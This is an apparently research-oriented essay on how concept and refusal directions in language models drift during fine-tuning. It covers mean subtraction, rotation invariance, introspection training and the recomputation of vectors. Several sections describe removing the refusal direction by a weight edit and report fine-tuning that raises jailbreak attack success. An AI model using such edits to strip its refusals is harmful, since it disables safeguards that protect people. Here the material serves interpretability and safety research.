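Some fine-tuning acts much like adding a vector. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters in single layers of Gemma 3 12B on narrow tasks, such as always choosing the risky option. They recorded what each adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The cosine similarities between each adapter's 40 vectors were almost all close to 1 or −1. In one task, replacing the adapter with a fixed vector taken from its outputs reproduced some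 of the learned behaviour, but less reliably.

A cosine similarity close to 1 or −1 shows that an adapter adds vectors along one line, but the amount it adds can still differ between nouns. If it does, subtracting the mean removes only the average amount.

Minder and colleagues found activation shifts in 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens. Adding this average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made it produce text that resembled its fine-tuning data. For example, a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes wrote about cake baking when they added the shift and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. A "justice" vector computed from that model's activations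 with the original model's control average would contain a similar shift, so injecting it might also make the model write about cakes.

The shift seems to be specific to narrow training. Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace, and adding unrelated text equal to only a tenth of the fine-tuning data reduced the shift substantially. Thompson and colleagues trained a model only on questions about injected vectors, which is also narrow training and could well produce such a shift.

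Adding a constant vector at each layer can produce most of the accuracy gain from full training. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained one such vector per layer on mathematics problems and kept all the original weights fixed. Across 16 combinations of model, training data and test, accuracy was between 6.9 points below and 7.9 points above that of full training. For Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B, trained and tested on the MATH dataset, accuracy rose from 28.7% to 65.3% with the vectors and to 70.4% with full training. The models are small and a few years old, and the result doesn't show that full training itself works by adding constant vectors.

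A constant cancels exactly only if training adds it at layer ℓ. If training adds it earlier, the layers in between process it differently for different prompts. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* measured this in Qwen2.5 Math 7B. One layer after the injection, the shifts at individual tokens had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their average, and in later layers the similarity was lower but stayed above 0.3. At 0.8, the part of the shift that varies is three-quarters as long as the part in the average direction, and at 0.3 it is more than three times as long. The shifts at the last token of noun prompts are probably more uniform, because the prompts differ in only one word.

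### Which part of a change cancels?

For a small change Δθ in the weights, the change in the concept vector is approximately

Δv(c) ≈ G(c) · Δθ − Ḡ · Δθ

Here the matrix G(c) gives how fast each entry of the noun's activation changes with each weight, and Ḡ is its average over the control nouns. The subtraction cancels the change that the noun shares with the average control noun. The formula ignores terms that grow with the square of Δθ, so it is more accurate over a few training steps than over many.

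A single weight matrix makes this concrete. In most current models, one part of each layer computes an internal list of numbers, m(c), and multiplies it by a matrix W to get its output. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show that a small change ΔW adds ΔW · m(c) to this output. If the layer is the one where the researcher records activations, the concept vector changes by

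ΔW · [m(c) − m̄]

where m̄ is the average of m over the control nouns. The change therefore affects the concept vector only through the difference between m(c) and m̄.

Suppose an adapter adds 6u to the activation for "bread" and an average of 5u to those for the control nouns, where u is a fixed vector. Subtracting the control average cancels five-sixths of the change, so the "bread" vector changes by u. But if u is perpendicular to the original "bread" vector and equally long, the new vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the original.

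A concept vector can also change when the noun's own activation doesn't. If training on furniture catalogues changes the control average from (10, 1, 1) to (10, 1, 3) and leaves "bread" at (10, 4, 5), the "bread" vector changes from (0, 3, 4) to (0, 3, 2). The cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is 0.94. Every concept vector shifts by the same amount, as it would with different control words, so a researcher who sees all the vectors move together should check the control nouns first.

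Larger changes are easier to analyse if they are linear. If training turns every activation h into Mh + t, where M is a matrix and t a constant vector, subtracting the mean cancels t. The original concept vector v therefore becomes Mv when recomputed. Adila and colleagues found that linear changes to a model's activations were enough to recover the behaviour of a fine-tuned model, so fine-tuning probably does more to activations than add a constant.

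### When the whole space rotates

If M is a rotation, a concept vector can change completely while the model's behaviour stays exactly the same. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove this in *SliceGPT* and call it computational invariance. Their construction works for any orthogonal matrix Q, which means any rotation or reflection that preserves lengths and angles:

1. Apply Q to the token embeddings, so that every token starts with rotated numbers.
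2. Change the input weights of each block (the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer) so that they undo Q. The block then computes the same internal numbers as before.
3. Apply Q to the block's output weights, so that its output fits the rotated residual stream.
4. Change the weights of the final scoring step so that they undo Q.

In the example, let Q turn (a, b, c) into (a, −c, b):

| | Original model | Rotated model |
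|---|---|---|
| Vector for "bread" | (0, 3, 4) | (0, −4, 3) |
| Vector for "milk" | (0, 1, 5) | (0, −5, 1) |
| Cosine similarity of "bread" and "milk" | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Numbers that score the word "bread" | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, −0.8, 0.6) |
| Score from the model's own "bread" vector | 5 | 5 |
| Score from the old "bread" vector | 5 | 0 |

The two models give the same answer to every prompt, so comparing their ordinary answers can't reveal the rotation. But the old "bread" vector is perpendicular to the recomputed one and no longer raises the score. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random rotation would leave nearly every old vector almost perpendicular to its recomputed version.

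The invariance holds under certain conditions:

- All blocks must use the same rotation, because the residual stream adds their outputs together.
- The normalisation before each block must treat all directions alike. RMSNorm, the usual kind in current models, divides an activation by its length, which a rotation doesn't change. It often also multiplies each entry by a learned scale, which the next weights must first absorb. LayerNorm, an older kind, subtracts the mean of the activation's entries. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this singles out one direction, so Ashkboos and colleagues first convert such models to RMSNorm.
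- The model must not rescale a block's output entry by entry before adding it to the residual stream, since no weights follow that could absorb the scales. Gemma 3 has a normalisation step at this point, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

Engineers sometimes rotate models to compress them. Ashkboos and colleagues use rotation to remove up to 25% of a model's weights with little loss of performance, and *QuaRot* (2024) uses it to run models with 4-bit numbers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) points out that such a change can go undetected, which matters when checking whether one model is a copy of another. Concept vectors from the original model may therefore not work in a compressed version that a researcher downloads.

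### Why ordinary training stays far from a full rotation

A full rotation would require large changes to the weights in every block, and the blocks would have to change together. Applying a random rotation to a weight matrix changes it by about 1.4 times its own size. But fine-tuned models stay very close to their original weights, according to research that Minder and colleagues cite.

Training also doesn't favor such a change. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss (the measure of error) fastest. A rotation that the other weights compensate for leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component in that direction. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (Yang and Ziyin, 2025) derives this as part of a general result about changes that preserve a network's output. The argument holds exactly only for plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual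 method for training language models, scales the step for each weight separately, so its steps can have a component along a rotation as a side effect.

LoRA adapters have a stricter limit. The rank of a change to a matrix is the number of independent directions it involves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that an adapter of rank r can't produce a change of rank above 2r, regardless of how training starts, so the limit for a rank-64 adapter is 128. A random rotation of the 5,376 dimensions in Gemma 3 27B would generally require changes of far higher rank. A rotation confined to a few directions would require changes of lower rank, but it would still have to change the token embeddings, which adapters usually leave fixed.

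A finding in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2025) seems to contradict this picture. The paper compares Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B with versions trained to follow instructions or to reason at length. It describes each weight matrix by its singular vectors, a set of input directions and matching output directions, and its singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches each direction. Training multiplied the main singular values by a nearly uniform factor and rotated each matrix's input directions in almost the same way as its output directions.

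These rotations need not change the matrix much. If a matrix stretches two directions equally, rotating the input and output pairs of singular vectors by the same angle leaves the matrix unchanged. If the two stretch factors are similar, even a small change to the matrix can rotate its singular vectors a lot. He and Cao also found a separate rotation for each matrix, whereas computational invariance requires one rotation for the whole residual stream. Their result is therefore compatible with concept vectors that barely move, but only measuring the vectors before and after training can show whether they do.

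## How far do concept directions move when a model is trained?

No published study appears to have measured how far concept vectors for nouns move during training, but researchers have measured similar directions, such as one for refusing harmful requests. In the language models with reported figures, the cosine similarity between the direction before and after training ranges from almost 1 to 0.37. Some of the highest values come from raw activations, which can stay nearly the same while the concept vectors change completely.

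### How raw activations can hide a change

Suppose the shared offset is ten times as long as the part of the activation that is specific to "bread", and training turns the specific part by 90 degrees:

| | Before training | After training | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation for "bread" | (10, 1, 0) | (10, 0, 1) | 0.99 |
| Control average | (10, 0, 0) | (10, 0, 0) | 1.00 |
| Concept vector | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0.00 |

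The dot product of the two activations is 100, all of it from the offset. Each activation has length √101, so their cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99. Subtracting the control average removes the offset and leaves two perpendicular vectors.

More generally, suppose the offset is k times as long as the concept part and perpendicular to it, and training turns the concept part by an angle φ. The raw cosine similarity is then

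(k² + cos φ) / (k² + 1)

| Length of offset relative to concept part (k) | Turned by 30° | Turned by 90° | Turned by 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.933 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 0.987 | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 0.962 | 0.923 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.980 |

With k = 10, the raw cosine is still 0.98 even when the concept part is reversed. In the middle layers of Qwen3 8B, the activations of unrelated tokens have an average cosine similarity of 0.99, so a cosine similarity of 0.99 between old and new activations is weak evidence that a concept's direction stayed the same.

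Comparing raw activations can also exaggerate the change. If training adds the same constant to every activation, the cosine similarity between raw activations before and after training can fall, but subtracting the mean removes the constant from the concept vector.

### Measurements on raw activations

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, compared the two kinds of evidence in Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model with 26 layers. Chopra trained all the weights of four copies, each on a different task, and compared their activations with the original model's, token by token, without subtracting a mean. Chopra also passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The weights in this sum show which features are active and how strongly. The largest changes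 came from training on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another:

| Layer | Raw activations | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

The autoencoder subtracts a learned constant before it computes features, which may remove much of the offset. It also sets a feature to zero if its score is below a threshold, so a small change in the activation can switch a feature on or off. But 0.557 isn't the cosine similarity between an old and a new concept vector. Chopra kept using an autoencoder trained on the original model, so a constant that training added to every activation could also change the features, although it would cancel in a concept vector.

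A further analysis suggests that the changes varied from token to token. Chopra subtracted the average change over all tokens and examined the remaining variance. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68–89% of it, depending on the task. At layer 22, the largest direction Chopra singled out accounted for only 17–33%, so the variation there was spread over many directions.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, also left the offset in. For each concept, they scaled the activations of 50 examples to length 1, averaged them, and used the direction of the average as the concept's axis. They measured how far each axis moved by cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity).

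In one experiment, Qwen2-VL, a model that takes images and text, was trained to answer questions about pictures. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and changed only a LoRA adapter. The axes of visual concepts moved by about 0.026 in the last layer and hardly at all in the four earlier layers checked. For comparison, axes computed from two separate sets of 50 images with the same weights differ by about 0.014 on average.

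If a concept's own part is about a sixth as long as the offset, turning that part by 90 degrees would give a distance of 0.026. But it seems more likely that training mainly changed the offset the concepts share, because the individual concepts that Tang and colleagues plotted all moved by similar amounts, between 0.018 and 0.033. In that case, mean subtraction would cancel most of the movement.

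In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 500 school mathematics problems, again with reinforcement learning. The average axis moved by less than 0.000007 at every layer they checked. A change this small is informative despite the offset, because with k = 10 it means the concept part turned by at most about 2 degrees. The training also had little effect on behaviour, raising accuracy on new problems from 51.2% to 53.6%.

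### Measurements with a mean subtracted

Most measurements that use mean subtraction are of the refusal direction. Researchers compute it by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. As with the noun recipe, this cancels any offset the two groups of prompts share.

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, recomputed the refusal direction at several checkpoints while they trained LoRA adapters for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The training data combined reasoning problems with general conversations, and none of it was intended to weaken refusals. The direction drifted steadily away from its starting point in all three models. Du and colleagues describe the drift as significant, but they plot the similarities for each layer without listing the values.

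Part of a measured drift can come from the choice of prompts. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) computed refusal directions from resampled prompts with the same weights, and their cosine similarities were mostly above 0.9. In the early and middle layers of post-trained Qwen3 8B, however, the similarity was only 0.7–0.8. A similarity of 0.8 between two checkpoints might therefore reflect the prompts rather than the training, unless the researcher used the same prompts for both. The noun recipe avoids this problem because the same prompt and weights always give the same vector.

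Cosine similarity also ignores changes in length. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore tracks the length and rotation of the refusal direction. Neither measurement shows whether the model still uses the direction, so the study also removes it from the activations and measures how much the refusal rate falls.

Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, compared base models, which have learned mainly to continue text, with the chat versions that developers trained from them. To find a direction for explaining by analogy, Xu averaged activations for prompts such as "Explain [concept] using an analogy" and subtracted the average for prompts for a technical explanation. At the best-matching layers, the directions from the base and chat versions had a cosine similarity of 0.94–0.97 in Qwen2.5 models, but 0.37–0.66 in Gemma 2 models. The similarity may be lower at other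 layers.

Xu attributes the difference to Qwen2.5's pretraining, which included instructions and answers, unlike Gemma 2's. This is plausible, but the two families differ in many other ways. The Gemma base models also don't follow instructions, so a request for an analogy may affect them and chat models quite differently. The same problem would arise with "Tell me about bread".

In *SHIFT* (2026), Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov compared the image generator Flux.1[dev] with Flux.1[schnell], a distilled version that needs far fewer steps to produce an image. For each model, they computed a direction for nudity from 135 pairs of prompts with and without the concept. The two models' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 across 19 blocks, with a minimum of 0.537. The similarity with the direction for a different concept was 0.251, and random directions averaged 0.

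A similarity of 0.709 means an angle of about 45 degrees, but vectors from Flux.1[schnell] worked almost as well in Flux.1[dev] as its own. On 4,703 prompts, a detector found 605 instances of exposed body parts in the images from Flux.1[dev]. Subtracting the model's own vectors reduced this to 152, and subtracting those from Flux.1[schnell] reduced it to 156. The method also changes a separate summary of the prompt, which may account for part of the effect. A difference of this size may matter more when the model has to recognise a direction, since the model that Rivera and Africa trained was clearly worse at detecting vectors about this far from the usual ones.

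### Holding a direction in place

Du and colleagues suspected that drift was one reason why fine-tuning makes models less safe, and tested this by limiting the drift. Let r be the refusal direction before training, scaled to length 1. For each token of a training answer, at every layer, they recorded the dot product of r with the original model's activation. During training, they added a penalty for any change in this number:

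total loss = ordinary loss + α · (sum of the changes along r)

If r = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and the original activation is (10, 4, 5), their dot product is 6.4. If training changes the activation to (10, 4, 7), the dot product rises to 8.0, and the method penalizes the change of 1.6. If training changes it to (10, 8, 2) instead, the dot product is still 6.4 and there is no penalty. The method therefore penalizes movement along the old direction but not perpendicular to it, so the recomputed direction can still turn.

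Because the drift was sharpest at the start, Du and colleagues also tried a strong penalty early in training, followed by ordinary training without one. In a third version, they added 1,000 safety examples. The results for Llama 2 7B were:

| Training | Successful attacks | Accuracy on reasoning task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 41.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 66.0% |
| Mild penalty throughout | 28.8% | 66.2% |
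| Strong penalty early | 20.5% | 66.4% |
| Safety examples only | 35.3% | 66.8% |
| Strong early penalty and safety examples | 12.9% | 67.0% |

The penalty kept the recomputed direction closer to the original, especially in the deeper layers, without reducing accuracy. The mild version helped much less in Llama 3 8B, where it lowered the attack success rate only from 71.3% to 62.7%.

These results are consistent with drift causing unsafe behaviour, but they don't isolate drift as the cause. The penalty holds the activations themselves in place, which could preserve refusals even if the direction's rotation had no effect.

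### The missing measurement for nouns

No one seems to have compared noun vectors, such as those for "bread", before and after training using the same prompt, layer and control words. This is true both for ordinary fine-tuning and for a base model and its chat version. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* comes closest, since it uses noun vectors from both base and instruct models. However, it injects each vector only into the model it came from, and its aim was to test the models rather than to compare the vectors.

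The refusal direction may be a poor guide to how far noun vectors move. Chat training deliberately shapes when a model refuses, and later fine-tuning can easily counteract that. Ordinary training puts less pressure on how a model represents a noun such as "bread", so noun vectors might move less. This reasoning doesn't apply to introspection training, which rewards the model for its responses to the noun vectors themselves.

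The experiment would take little compute, since each noun and each control word needs only one short run per checkpoint. Researchers could judge whether a cosine similarity of 0.9 is low by comparing it with the similarity they get from rewording the prompt while keeping the weights fixed. Comparing a base model with its chat version would take more care because the base model may never have seen the chat template, so its activation at the template's last token may not correspond to the chat model's.

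### Does an edit along a direction survive training?

A separate question is whether a change made along a direction keeps its effect after more training. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), Glass, Tucker and colleagues built such changes into the weights of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights. If d is a direction of length 1 and W a matrix that writes to the residual stream, they replaced W with

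W′ = W − a · d(dᵀW)

With a = 1, this removes everything the matrix would write along d. For example, if d is (0, 0.6, 0.8), an output of (1, 3, 4) becomes (1, 0, 0). A smaller a removes only part of it, and a plus sign in place of the minus strengthens it. Glass and colleagues weakened or removed the refusal direction, and in separate copies strengthened a direction for brief answers. They then trained all the weights, either on written examples or with reinforcement learning from a model of human preferences. The averages over the five models were:

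| | Refusals of harmful requests | Length of answers in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 90% | 107.8 |
| After the edit | 6% | 60.7 |
| After the edit and training on examples | 61% | 68.6 |
| After the edit and reinforcement learning | 7% | 59.4 |

The averages combine very different results. Training on examples returned both behaviours to about their original levels in SOLAR 10.7B, but the three Llama models' answers stayed as short as they were after the edit or became shorter.

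About 0.1% of the written examples were refusals, which may explain why refusing came back more than long answers did. The reinforcement learning also discouraged harmful answers, but only by giving them lower scores. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning in general preserves edits better.

Training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run, even where the behaviour returned. This is not very surprising, because fine-tuning usually changes weights very little, but it shows that researchers can't tell from the weights alone whether an edit still works.

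Glass and colleagues conclude that the models refused through other mechanisms after training, which the study did not trace. The experiment suggests that drift can be extreme, but it doesn't measure drift because the refusal direction was not recomputed after training. In the three Llama models, the edit removed nearly everything along the old direction, and most of it stayed removed while refusals rose to 45–63%. The difference between the requests these models now refuse and those they answer must therefore lie mostly in other directions, so a recomputed refusal direction would probably be almost perpendicular to the old one.

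### What the size of the drift depends on

The measurements differ too much for a direct ranking, especially because some include the offset:

| Study | Models and training | Mean subtracted? | Cosine similarity, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chopra | Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuning of all weights | no | 0.96 or higher |
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B, reinforcement learning | no | above 0.99999 on average |
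| Tang and colleagues | Qwen2-VL, reinforcement learning with LoRA | no | 0.97–0.98 in the last layer |
| Tang and colleagues | CLIP image model, pretraining | no | 0.13–0.35 in the last block |
| Xu | Gemma 2, base and chat versions | yes | 0.37–0.66 |
| Xu | Qwen2.5, base and chat versions | yes | 0.94–0.97 |
| Konovalova and colleagues | Flux.1, original and distilled versions | yes | 0.71 on average |

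The amount and kind of training seem to matter most. Tang and colleagues used the same measure in all their experiments and found that pretraining moved the axes far more than reinforcement learning did, even though they measured pretraining only from the tenth pass through the data. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, was still forming its concepts then, whereas reinforcement learning adjusted models that already had them.

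Drift is fastest at the start of training. Du and colleagues saw the largest shift after the first of ten passes through their data, and suggest that the high initial loss causes large weight updates. Chopra's results show the same pattern within a single pass. In the three tasks with 2,000 training examples, the first 400 examples accounted for 59–81% of the total fall in the similarity of autoencoder features at layer 22.

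Concept directions usually move more in later layers. This is expected if every layer's weights change, because a late activation includes the changes from all the layers before it. In Qwen2 7B, however, the refusal direction drifted most in the middle layers, although it also moved a lot in the deep layers. Introspection experiments often inject vectors about two-thirds of the way through a model, so measurements from early layers may underestimate the drift that affects those experiments.

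How far a direction moves also depends on the concept and the training data. In the mathematics experiment, most concepts hardly changed, but in the last layer the activations for "minute" became more tightly clustered around an axis that barely moved. A direction can therefore stay stable while the model changes how consistently it uses that direction. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested published models that others had fine-tuned from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. Compared with the original, one model's safety score was 14.2 points lower and another's was 6.2 points higher. These are changes in behaviour rather than in a direction, but they are a reason not to assume that drift measured in one training run will carry over to another, even from the same starting weights.

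## When are vectors recomputed during training, and why?

Researchers recompute concept vectors during training so that a model learns to report its current concepts rather than the ones it had before training. Thompson and colleagues did this every 50 training steps. They did not test whether it improved results, and other introspection studies have reached high accuracy with vectors computed only once.

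### The study by Thompson and colleagues

Thompson and colleagues wanted a fairly small open model that reliably reports injected concepts, so that other researchers could study how it does so. They trained two LoRA adapters for the chat version of Gemma 3 27B. One learned only to detect an injection, while the other also learned to name the concept, with detection and naming questions mixed throughout training.

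They used 100 of their 500 nouns for the control set and 300 for the training vectors. They used another 50 for validation, to decide when to stop training, and kept the last 50 for the final test. Each prompt explained that researchers can alter a model's activations and then told the model how to answer. Some prompts asked for "yes" or "no", while others assigned arbitrary codes, such as "east" for an injection and "west" for none, so a model couldn't succeed just by learning to say "yes". Combining 20 explanations with 20 instructions gave 400 detection prompts. Each appeared 30 times, half of them with an injection, for a total of 12,000 examples.

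The researchers injected the concept vectors at layer 42. A strength of 1, with no injection while the model wrote its answer, worked as well as higher strengths or a longer injection.

To keep a vector such as "car" in line with the model's own changing representation of a car, they followed this schedule:

- Every 50 training steps, they recomputed the control average and the training vectors.
- Before every evaluation on the validation nouns, they recomputed the control average and the validation vectors. These evaluations took place every 100 steps.
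- Before each test, they recomputed all the vectors.

The results on the 50 test nouns were:

| | Untrained model | Trained to detect | Trained to detect and name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection | 37.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Reported an injection when there was none | 75.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Named the injected concept | 0% | 2.6% | 84.6% |
| Asked for a name, correctly reported no injection | 51.8% | 50.6% | 100% |

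The untrained model, which had an extra instruction to answer briefly, reported injections more often when there were none. Some of the trained model's naming errors were near misses, such as "perspicuity" for "perception".

Learning to detect injections hardly helped the model name the injected concepts. This makes sense if the model detects something that all the injected vectors share. Neither adapter clearly helped with questions about an injected concept's properties, though these tests were very small. When asked whether the concept was living or nonliving, the model trained only on detection answered "living" for concrete, symbols and spears as well as for popes. Training also did not significantly improve control over concepts.

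Thompson and colleagues report no run without recomputation, so the benefit of recomputing is unknown. If the vectors had been computed only once, the naming rate might have been lower than 84.6%, or the same. They also don't report how far the vectors moved, which they could have measured by comparing each new "car" vector with the previous one.

### The training loop

In pseudocode, with `activation` defined as in the basic recipe, the procedure is roughly:

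```
recompute(nouns):
    # adapter on, dropout off, no injection
    average = mean of activation(b, 42) for b in control_nouns
    return {c: activation(c, 42) - average, for each c in nouns}

vectors = recompute(training_nouns)

for step = 1, 2, 3, ...:
    for each example in the next batch:
        if the example has a noun:
            add vectors[noun] at layer 42, at every prompt token
        compute the loss on the correct answer
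    update the adapter, treating the vectors as constants

    if step is a multiple of 50:
        vectors = recompute(training_nouns)
    if step is a multiple of 100:
        validation_vectors = recompute(validation_nouns)
        measure the validation loss
        stop after 4 evaluations in a row without improvement

test_vectors = recompute(test_nouns)
```

The adapter must be on when the researcher recomputes the vectors, because without it the model has its original weights and produces the old vectors. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the adapter during training, must be off, or the same noun would produce a slightly different vector each time.

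Training stopped after four evaluations in a row in which the validation loss failed to improve by at least 0.001. A run therefore couldn't end before about step 500, which is enough time for about ten recomputations. All the detection runs in the final round stopped before completing one pass through the training set.

### What recomputing costs

Each recomputation during training uses 400 short prompts, 100 for the control nouns and 300 for the training nouns. The model writes no replies, and the computation can stop at layer 42 of 62.

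A rough estimate shows how this compares with the cost of training. Suppose that each training step uses 8 examples of 75 tokens, that a noun prompt has 15 tokens, and that training on a token costs twice as much as reading it. The cost of recomputing then depends on the schedule:

| Schedule | Noun prompts per 50 steps | Added to the cost of training |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0% |
| All nouns, every 50 steps | 400 | 7% |
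| Control nouns and the nouns in the current batch, every step | 5,200 | 88% |
| All nouns, every step | 20,000 | 339% |

The third schedule gives the model exactly the same training as the fourth, because a step uses only the vectors in its own batch. About half of the 8 examples have an injection, so each step needs about 4 concept nouns and the 100 control nouns. Most of the remaining computation is for the control nouns, and a researcher could reduce it by using fewer of them.

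An inefficient program can make recomputation much slower. Rivera and Africa report that extracting the vectors for one model took about 30 minutes and training it took about four hours. They give the number of training steps as about 4,500, although their dataset and batch size imply about 3,400. At 30 minutes each time, recomputing every 50 steps would take 34–45 hours, many times longer than the training. Much of the 30 minutes was probably overhead, such as loading the model, because about 650 short prompts should take far less time on the GPU they used.

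Vectors based on sentences also take more compute than vectors based on nouns. Hahami and colleagues used at least 20 sentences for each of their 500 abstract concepts, so recomputing all of these vectors would take at least 10,000 runs, while one pass of their training has only 1,000 examples.

### What each schedule teaches the model

The schedule determines which vectors the model learns to report:

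| Option | What the model learns to report | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors fixed from the start | the original model's concepts | they may no longer match its own |
| Recomputing every 50 steps | its concepts as they were at most 50 steps ago | the vectors change during training |
| Recomputing every step | its current concepts | high cost |
| Training only the layers after the injection | its current concepts, which stay the same at the injection layer | the earlier layers can't adapt to the task |

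Fixed vectors keep the model's task stable, because the word "car" always has the same vector. The model also learns to report its current concept of a car, as long as its own representation stays close to that vector. If the representation moves away, the training examples don't reveal the change, because "car" is still the correct answer for the old vector.

Training only the later layers (the last 20 in Gemma 3 27B) leaves the vectors unchanged and may reduce accuracy only slightly. An injection at layer 42 can't affect earlier layers while the model reads the prompt, so only the later layers can turn the injected vector into the first word of an answer. The earlier layers can help only indirectly, for example by processing the question differently.

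Rivera and Africa found evidence that detection happens in the later layers of Gemma 2 9B. They injected a vector at layer 28 and held the attention outputs of layers 29–41 at their values from a run without an injection. This brought detection close to its level without an injection, while holding only layers 29 and 30 had a smaller effect. Their adapters still changed the weights in all layers, as did those of Thompson and colleagues.

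This option is more limited when researchers inject at many different layers. Hahami and colleagues chose a layer at random from six between layer 0 and layer 15. To keep all those vectors fixed, a researcher could train only the layers after layer 15. The smallest Llama model has 16 layers, numbered from 0, so there would be none left to train. The 8-billion-weight version has 32, so half could still be trained.

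*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learns a direction for each concept as part of its weights and uses it to make predictions, so nobody has to estimate the vectors. To steer the model, the researchers scale this direction to length 1 and add it. If further training changes the direction, the current version is available in the weights. Most models aren't built this way, so researchers still have to compute vectors from the models' activations.

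### The moving target

Recomputing vectors changes the task while the model is learning it. After 50 steps the model may have learned to name one "car" vector, and the next batch contains a slightly different one. What the model has learned still applies if the vectors change slowly, but if they change quickly, the model has to relearn during part of each interval between recomputations.

Small changes in a vector's direction probably matter little for detection, since the model Rivera and Africa trained also detected most vectors from other extraction methods that give similar directions. Naming the concept may be more sensitive to these changes, since the model has to distinguish "car" from similar concepts such as "truck".

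A researcher could measure the effect of recomputing the vectors by comparing the loss on the same examples just before and after. If the loss hardly changes, the interval could be longer, but if it jumps, the old vectors were out of date. Because concept directions tend to move fastest at the start of training, recomputing often at first and less often later might work best.

Recomputation can also fail. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) trained models to refuse harmful requests even when the refusal direction was missing from their activations. The researchers tried to update this direction during training but found it "very unstable". The direction had to make the model refuse harmless requests when added and answer harmful ones when removed, and the updated directions often failed to meet both requirements. The researchers went back to a direction computed before training, which was enough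 to improve safety.

Noun vectors should be more stable than the refusal direction when recomputed, because they always come from the same layer and token. The refusal direction came from a search over many layers and token positions, so a small change in the weights could lead the search to pick a different candidate. The refusal training also interfered with the direction that the researchers were trying to recompute.

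Another way to deal with a changing target is to slow the change. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B to explain how parts of a prompt affect its answers. In one task, the prompt included a hint such as "Hint: A", and the model had to say whether its answer would change without the hint. The explanations it was trained to give were based on its behaviour before training. But training also changed this behaviour, so some explanations became wrong. For example, the original model might answer A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B both times.

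To limit such changes, Guo and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original answers:

total loss = loss on explanations + λ · (change in ordinary answers)

The answers still changed somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour needed different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time in the hint task and 63% of the time in a harder task about refusals. Without the penalty, behaviour changed more and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. So training on out-of-date examples can still teach a model about its current behaviour, if that behaviour doesn't change too much.

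This is encouraging for fixed concept vectors, but in the experiment by Guo and colleagues, the correct answers go out of date. With fixed concept vectors, the injected vector goes out of date while "car" remains the correct answer. Slow change may also not be enough, since an experiment with different learning rates gave some evidence against that explanation.

### Mixing old and new activations

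A recomputation schedule is safe only if each vector comes from a single set of weights, because combining activations from old and new weights can add the same error to every vector.

During introspection training, such an error could produce a false success. The error would be present on every trial with an injection and absent from all others, so a model could detect every injection by recognising the error, without using anything specific to the nouns. The model couldn't name the concepts this way, so very good detection combined with poor naming would be a warning sign. It wouldn't be proof, because the model that Thompson and colleagues trained only on detection shows the same pattern, even though their schedule recomputes the control average along with each group of vectors.

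Keeping an old concept vector is safer than computing one from a mix of old and new weights. Subtracting the original model's control average from its noun activation at least gives a correct concept vector for that model.

### Could training make concepts easier to report?

If researchers recompute the vectors, a model could in principle improve its score by changing its concepts instead of getting better at reporting them. In the running example, the "bread" vector is (0, 3, 4). Suppose the model's later layers report an injection only when the injected vector's dot product with (0, 0.6, 0.8) is above 8. For "bread" the dot product is 5, so the model misses it. Training could raise the dot product to 10 by doubling the later layers' numbers to (0, 1.2, 1.6). It could also raise it to 10 by changing the earlier layers so that the "bread" vector becomes (0, 6, 8).

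Ordinary training doesn't directly reward this second solution. Let L be the loss, θ the weights and v the injected vector. The full effect of the weights on the loss has two parts:

dL/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + (∂L/∂v) · (dv/dθ)

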